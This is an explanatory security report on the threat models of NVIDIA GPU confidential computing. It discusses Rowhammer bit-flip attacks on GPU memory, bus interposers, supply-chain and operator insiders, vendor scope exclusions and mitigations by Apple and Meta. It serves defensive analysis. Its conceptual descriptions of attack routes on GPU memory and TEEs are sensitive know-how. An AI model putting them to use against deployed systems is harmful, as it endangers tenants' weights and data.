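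HBM3 and later versions add on-die ECC, which corrects errors inside the memory chip before the data reaches the GPU. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards with this feature use it automatically. A harmful set of flips would have to get past both on-die ECC and the GPU's own ECC. But on-die ECC is vulnerable to multiple flips, and researchers have carried out Rowhammer attacks on DDR5 modules that have it.

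Starting with the A100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program it affects and stop using the damaged page of memory. NVIDIA describes these as error-recovery features. They make it harder to crash other users' programs, but they can't respond to a triple bit flip that the GPU wrongly treats as a corrected error.

### Who could hammer a GPU in CC mode?

In CC mode, the host can't run programs on a tenant's GPU because it lacks the session keys. An attacker outside the CVM therefore can't carry out any of the GPU attacks described above.

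The host might have one indirect way to hammer protected memory. Part of the H100's memory lies outside the CPR, and the host can read it over PCIe. If a row there is next to a row inside the CPR, repeated reads might disturb the protected row. PCIe can carry small reads fast enough for this, but the GPU's second-level cache would probably handle most of them without opening the row in HBM. No one seems to have tested this publicly. NVIDIA could rule out this attack by leaving a few rows unused at the boundary, if it doesn't already.

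A program inside the tenant's CVM is a more realistic attacker. If a company runs jobs for several customers in one CVM, a malicious job might use its GPU access to hammer the GPU's memory. A corrupted page table could then expose the other customers' prompts or the company's weights. CC mode would make it harder to extend the attack from the GPU to the CVM, since the GPU can't directly access the CVM's private memory. The attacker might still reach the CVM through driver bugs like those used in GPUBreach.

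If tenants share a GPU, one might be able to alter another's memory without reading it. GPUHammer requires the attacker's and victim's data to be in the same memory bank, which can happen when tenants take turns on a GPU. With NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, the risk would depend on whether one tenant's memory rows can be next to another's. The successful attacks all used cards without this feature.

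A dishonest operator could also prepare an attack by hammering a GPU to map its weak cells before renting it out. A reset wipes the data but doesn't repair those cells, so the map could later help an accomplice with a program in the CVM.

### What encryption and MACs would change

Encrypting HBM would not prevent bit flips, but it could change their effect. The table shows what would happen to a flip that got past ECC.

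| Protection | Effect on the data | Would the GPU notice? |
|---|---|---|
| None | The same bit changes | No |
| Counter-mode encryption | The same bit changes | No |
| AES-XTS encryption | A 16-byte block becomes random | No |
| Encryption with a MAC | The GPU rejects the data | Yes |

Counter mode gives no protection here because it uses XOR, so flipping a bit of ciphertext flips the same bit of plaintext. With AES-XTS, the attacker can't control how a flip changes the plaintext. The page-table entries that GPUThor targeted are 16 bytes long, so if one fills a single AES block, any flip would scramble the whole entry. The attacker could then no longer predict where the changed entry will point, which the attack depends on. An attack could still rely on a lucky result, as DDRop's attack on TDX's debug setting does.

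Encrypting memory with AES-XTS could make it easier for an attacker to ruin a model's accuracy. With plaintext weights, the attacker has to flip a particular bit, such as the top bit of an exponent. With AES-XTS, flipping any bit in a block would randomise all eight of its 16-bit weights. In the common FP16 format, half of all bit patterns are infinite, invalid or at least 2 in magnitude, while most weights are much smaller. A random block has a 99.6% chance of containing at least one such value.

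Encryption would help with confidentiality, however. Lin and colleagues found that the data in neighbouring rows affects which bits flip, and suggest that an attacker might use the flips to learn that data. Ciphertext looks random whatever the plaintext is, so the flips would reveal little about the plaintext.

A MAC would almost certainly detect bits flipped by Rowhammer, since a random change has about a 1 in 2^64 chance of passing an 8-byte MAC. This protection wouldn't need counters or a hash tree because Rowhammer doesn't restore an old block together with its old MAC, but the MACs would still add memory traffic. An attacker could keep causing errors until the GPU became unusable, but CC mode doesn't guarantee protection against denial of service.

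### NVIDIA's advice

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on system-level ECC, the check performed by the GPU. On GDDR6 cards, this takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. According to Lin and colleagues, it was enough to stop GPUHammer and the three attacks from April 2026. (Sims reports that ECC could only slow GDDRHammer.)

GPUThor showed that ECC alone isn't enough on the A6000. NVIDIA has since updated its guidance, according to a security notice from OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for researchers. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors, and choosing data-centre products where security matters more. However, the triple-flip attack worked even with the IOMMU on.

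This advice is mainly for whoever runs the server. The IOMMU protects the host from a hijacked GPU, and in CC mode the tenant doesn't trust the host to configure it. ECC protects the tenant's own data, but NVIDIA's public documents don't make clear whether attestation would reveal that the host had turned ECC off.

Monitoring can fail too. Lin and colleagues found that the A6000's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. An ordinary program can also read this count, so an attacker could use it to detect a bit flip. In their tests, they used a faster signal, their program's running time, which rose from 4.5 ms to about 7.6 ms when the GPU corrected an error.

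## Which attackers do GPU vendors leave out of scope?

NVIDIA officially treats only denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope for a GPU in CC mode. Nertney published the list in a July 2023 white paper, and Nertney and Mandakolathur kept it when they extended the paper to Blackwell in August 2025. Both versions put software attacks, attacks on the cryptography, rollback to old software, replay of old data and "basic physical attacks" in scope.

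NVIDIA doesn't define "basic" or "sophisticated" in either version. Its one example of a basic attack is a bus interposer on PCIe or DDR memory. In its 2023 post on the H100, NVIDIA listed "physical attacks", without the adjective, among the threats that CC mode protects against. Someone who read only that list could conclude that CC mode protects against an attacker who opens the GPU package.

NVIDIA has also changed which connections it says an attacker might tap. In 2023, Nertney named both PCIe and NVLink, and wrote that the GPU encrypts everything that enters or leaves it. The 2025 version names only PCIe. By then, NVIDIA had introduced Hopper's multi-GPU mode, which leaves NVLink unencrypted. The list of in-scope attacks stayed the same, so a customer had to read the description of each mode to notice the difference.

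### Where "basic" ends

NVIDIA says its goals follow those of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that includes the main hardware and software makers. The group's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) describes basic and sophisticated physical attacks. Basic attacks include removing cold memory modules to read them, monitoring buses and caches, and plugging a device into an existing port. Sophisticated attacks typically need "long-term and/or invasive access to hardware", such as scraping a chip or probing it with an electron microscope.

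That gives two tests, how long the attacker needs and how much they have to damage, which sometimes give different results. The last column of the table below applies the consortium's wording to attacks from earlier sections.

| Attack | Opens the package? | Time needed | Basic or sophisticated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus interposer on DDR5 | No | Minutes to install | Basic |
| HBM test port | No | Unknown | Arguably basic |
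| Voltage glitching | No | Often weeks of tuning | Unclear |
| Electromagnetic probing | No, but may remove the heat sink | Days or longer | Unclear |
| Tapping HBM wires | Yes | Weeks to months | Sophisticated |

The first row is the most awkward for the industry because the consortium puts bus monitoring in scope, while AMD and Intel exclude bus interposers for the CPUs that NVIDIA's GPUs depend on.

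The consortium says that its descriptions are not formal definitions. It also leaves "grey areas", especially integrity, rollback and replay attacks, which only some vendors cover. It treats "gross" supply-chain changes, such as an added debugging port, as in scope, but excludes changes made while the chip is being manufactured.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, offers a more exact method. A laboratory can score an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. Smartcard makers have their chips tested this way. However, the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, notes that no Common Criteria profile covers TEEs for remote use, and that none of the AMD, Arm and Intel platforms had been through such an evaluation. Buyers therefore have no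 independent score that shows where a vendor's protection ends.

### Eight attackers

The table applies the findings of the earlier sections to a GPU in CC mode whose tenant checks attestation properly.

| Attacker | Access | Likely tools | What CC mode stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder with host control | Host software | Malicious hypervisor | Reading GPU memory over PCIe | CPU TEE flaws, metadata, timing |
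| Cloud administrator | Host software, firmware and settings | Management controller, altered boot firmware | The same, plus debug ports | The same, plus the provider's code in the CVM |
| Technician with minutes at a rack | Brief and perhaps supervised | Bus interposer, swapped parts | Reading PCIe traffic | CPU memory, with help from someone who controls the host |
| Operator with weeks of private access | Complete and unobserved | Bus interposers, glitching, electromagnetic probes | Reading PCIe traffic | Stolen CPU keys, glitched firmware, perhaps HBM |
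| Supply-chain attacker | Hardware before delivery | Implants, altered chips | Counterfeit GPUs, unsigned firmware | Altered silicon, copied keys, hidden probes |
| Buyer of discarded hardware | Unlimited, after the tenant has left | Anything, including destructive methods | Recovering old weights | Extracting the identity key, practising attacks |
| State laboratory | Hardware it buys, seizes or runs | Ion beams, electron microscopes, secret flaws | The cheapest routes | HBM, the GPU die and its keys |
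| Chip-vendor insider | Designs, signing keys, reference values | Malicious signed firmware | Very little | Almost everything |

CC mode protects best against remote intruders and cloud administrators, whose attacks it was designed to stop. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from a US non-profit research organisation, puts a malicious insider at the cloud provider first in its list of adversaries. ANSSI, however, considers confidential computing useful as an extra layer of defence but too weak to stop a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted attack.

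One of ANSSI's reasons concerns software. A cloud provider usually supplies the first code that runs in a CVM, and ANSSI found no provider that let customers check the whole chain from that code to the finished application. A rogue administrator might use a gap in the chain to add their own code. ANSSI wrote about CPUs, but its warning also applies to GPUs in CC mode because the CVM handles the weights and prompts before the GPU does.

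A buyer of discarded GPUs is unlikely to find old weights. HBM loses its data without power, and NVIDIA says the temporary session keys disappear when the GPU resets. But the identity key is permanent, and the buyer can destroy several GPUs while learning how to extract it and forge attestation reports. Owners could ask NVIDIA to revoke the certificates of retired GPUs, but this would make the GPUs worth less to honest buyers who want CC mode.

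Attestation only partly protects against tampering before delivery. It detects a GPU without a valid NVIDIA identity, but it wouldn't detect a passive probe soldered to the board, because it measures firmware and settings. Nertney writes that hardware makers give customers confidence that nobody could "meaningfully" modify a device in transit without detection. He also says NVIDIA destroys its copies of the identity keys during manufacturing, but an attacker inside the factory could try to copy the keys before then.

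### RAND's five categories

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research institute RAND, gives a more precise way to describe attackers by their resources. It defines five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each with a rough upper limit on people, time and money for one operation.

| Category | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
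| OC1: amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

Even an amateur (OC1) attacker could afford the parts for a DDR5 bus interposer, but lacks the skill to build it and a way into the data centre. A data-centre technician already has access and could pay someone to build the interposer or buy a finished one. The cost of equipment therefore no longer protects CPU memory from insiders.

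An attack on HBM would require specialists, spare GPUs, months of work and an ion-beam workstation. A new workstation alone could use up most of an OC3 attacker's budget, but an OC4 attacker's budget could cover everything.

RAND pairs these categories with five security levels. A system at Security Level 3 (SL3), for example, should probably stop an OC3 attacker. Nevo and colleagues recommend confidential computing, but only alongside measures such as fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access and an insider-threat programme. For SL5, they call for new hardware that holds the weights and lets users run the model without ever releasing the weights. They compare it with a hardware security module, a sealed device that banks use to store cryptographic keys. Today's GPUs in CC mode have some of the same functions but lack the sealed, tamper-detecting case.

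A later group, the SL5 Task Force, is working out how AI companies could reach the top level. It concentrates on features that take years to prepare, such as isolated networks and secure facilities, because a company can't easily add them to a finished data centre. Under this approach, the GPU is one part of a guarded site and doesn't have to withstand a state's attack by itself.

### Why the operator is the hard case

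Confidential computing is meant to protect data from whoever has custody of the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium says a TEE should keep out the infrastructure owner and anyone else with physical access, but it excludes attacks that need long-term access, which an infrastructure owner always has.

The operator has custody of the hardware, which gives it a combination of advantages that no other attacker has. It controls both the software and the hardware, and it can practise on identical GPUs, choose which machine a tenant gets, and wait for the right moment to attack.

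If an operator broke a GPU in a failed attack, the tenant would probably take it for an ordinary hardware fault. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, many of them caused by faulty GPUs or their memory.

An operator is usually a company with many employees, most of whom don't want to steal a customer's model. CC mode prevents a single administrator from copying the weights with a few commands. A thief would instead need special equipment, time alone with the server and probably accomplices, any of whom might reveal the plan. The consortium says it aims to make attacks by the owner not "economically or logically viable". CC mode partly achieves this for a large cloud company with a reputation to lose, but much less so if the company itself, or its government, decides to attack.

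### Four owners, four verdicts

The same GPU can be adequately or badly protected depending on who owns the building.

An AI laboratory that runs its own data centre is the least exposed to attacks on plaintext HBM, because it can guard the racks itself. Its main worries are hackers who break in over the network and employees who misuse their access, and CC mode helps against both. Plaintext HBM adds little risk for such a laboratory unless a state gets someone inside or tampers with the hardware before delivery.

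When the laboratory rents GPUs from a cloud provider, it does not employ the guards. CC mode still reduces the number of cloud employees who could steal the weights, which may be enough if the laboratory trusts the company but not every employee. ANSSI advises customers who fear a targeted attack by the provider itself to choose a provider they trust, or to use their own hardware in a place they control.

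Shipping weights to a customer is much riskier. A growing number of companies do this because banks, hospitals and governments often want to keep their data on their own premises. NVIDIA lists Dell and SpaceXAI as using CC mode on Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights at customers' sites, and Deepgram and Fortanix as doing the same for voice models. Much like a game console's owner, the customer can keep the hardware in private for years and may gain a lot from copying what it protects. If one customer extracts and publishes the weights, protecting them on other customers' servers becomes pointless.

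A model's developer can reduce the loss by shipping an older or smaller model instead of its best one. It can also require the server to request a new key regularly, which would let the developer cut off a customer it no longer trusts. Neither measure recovers weights that a customer has already copied.

The hardest case is verifying an agreement on AI between countries. Researchers have proposed having chips attest to what they compute, for example whether a cluster is training a model above an agreed size. The attacker would then be the chips' owner, a state with its own laboratories, thousands of GPUs to practise on and a strong motive to cheat. A few extracted attestation keys could be enough to make forbidden work look legal, even if the state never read any weights from HBM. NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and therefore the main attacker in this case,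 so CC mode alone can't support such an agreement. The parties would need inspections, or hardware that reveals tampering.

### How deployers fill the gap

Apple has published one of the most detailed accounts of physical checks on AI servers. It introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too large for an iPhone, using servers with its own chips. Apple described these steps:

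1. Before shipping a server, Apple takes high-resolution images of its components, seals it and activates a tamper switch.
2. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams inspect it again and compare records from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process.
3. Apple then issues a certificate for keys rooted in that server's hardware. A user's device refuses to send data to a server without one.

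Apple also makes it hard to target a particular person. Requests pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's network address, and the user's device encrypts each request for only some of the servers. An attacker who broke into one server would get a share of everyone's requests but couldn't steer a chosen victim's requests to it. This protects prompts much better than weights, because every server that runs the model needs the same weights.

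In 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that the new version combines CC mode on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, Intel TDX on the CPUs, and Google's Titan security chip. Google Cloud says the companies developed an open-source software stack for the host. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that Apple's core requirements haven't changed. They include keeping no user data after a request, giving administrators no privileged access while the service runs, and letting outsiders verify the software.

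Titan checks that a server starts with the right firmware, which helps protect against the administrator in the table. It wouldn't by itself detect a bus interposer that stays inactive during start-up. Intel excludes that attack from TDX's threat model, so protecting the memory modules in this system depends on physical security at Google's data centers and any inspections Apple requires there.

Meta takes a similar approach with Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp. It uses CVMs and GPUs in CC mode and sends requests through an outside relay so that Meta can't easily single out a user. Meta had Trail of Bits review the system, and ANSSI recommends the resulting 2025 report as a source of realistic attacks by a malicious host.

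Most deployers rely heavily on ordinary guards and locks. Google has said that fewer than 1% of its employees will ever enter one of its data centres. In its white paper, NVIDIA mentions restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks as familiar first steps. These measures work well against outsiders and lone technicians, but they do nothing against the operator, because the operator employs the guards.

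A tamper-responding enclosure could also protect against the operator. Some hardware security modules are wrapped in a tamper-detecting mesh, much like the shield on a smartcard chip. In 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed putting AI chips in a comparable enclosure with a security processor, partly so that countries could verify agreements. A GPU is harder to enclose than a hardware security module because coolant, power and fast network cables must pass through the barrier. The enclosure would also slow repairs, and a false alarm could disable an expensive server.

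### Proving where a machine stands

*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach et al., 2025) points out that attestation identifies the hardware and software but not who hosts them. Several of the researchers work for Flashbots, a company that uses TEEs for blockchain trading. The paper notes that TEEs could protect millions of dollars in such trading, so whoever hosts a machine has a strong reason to attack it.

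One remedy, along the lines Intel suggests, is for cloud providers to list the machines in each guarded site. Each CPU's attestation data includes an identifier, so a customer could reject reports from any machine not on the provider's list. An attacker could then no longer impersonate a cloud server with a key extracted at home, and would have to steal a key from a machine inside the provider's building.

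The same idea could work for GPUs, since Nertney writes that NVIDIA embeds a unique identifier in each one. The customer would still have to check that the CPU and GPU are in the same server, or a borrowed GPU report like the one in TEE.fail could pass.

A list can also go out of date. Providers move servers, replace parts and sell old equipment, so they would have to remove each machine from the list before it left the building.

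### Do the exclusions go too far, or the advertising?

Vendors have a reasonable argument for excluding some attackers. No product is secure against unlimited time and money, and the consortium states that there is no "absolute security". Gu and colleagues accept the exclusion of HBM probing because opening a modern GPU package is difficult and likely to destroy it. A GPU built to resist attacks by a state laboratory would probably cost more, run slower and be harder to repair, and most customers wouldn't want to pay for that. Customers can also learn from published exclusions what they have to protect by other means. In October 2025, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

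Critics answer that the industry has excluded attacks that are neither rare nor expensive. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) acknowledges that TEE.fail requires physical access but writes that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". A reader named Rob Stubbs objected in the comments that a CPU can hardly protect a whole server from physical attack, which would take the kind of tamper protection found in hardware security modules. Stubbs is right about the CPU's limits, but customers have been led to expect the protection Schneier describes.

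NVIDIA's current product page shows how those expectations arise. NVIDIA promises there to protect workloads "even from the host infrastructure provider" and describes a deployment on dedicated servers that keeps the provider "outside the trusted boundary". It says this security is possible wherever the infrastructure is located. The page doesn't mention that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which an infrastructure provider is unusually well placed to carry out. ANSSI complains that sellers across the industry often present confidential computing as equal to running a workload on one's own premises, although the hardware makers' security targets exclude physical attacks.

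The case for the exclusions is much stronger for HBM than for CPU memory, because tapping HBM in a running GPU is "sophisticated" in any sensible sense, while fitting a cheap interposer to the CPU's memory bus is not. A customer who uses a GPU in CC mode is exposed to both attacks.

NVIDIA could settle much of the argument without changing its hardware by replacing "basic" and "sophisticated" with figures for the time, equipment and access an attack requires, as Common Criteria evaluators do. It could publish these figures alongside its promise to keep the provider out. A company about to ship its weights to a customer could then compare the figures with the customer's resources.
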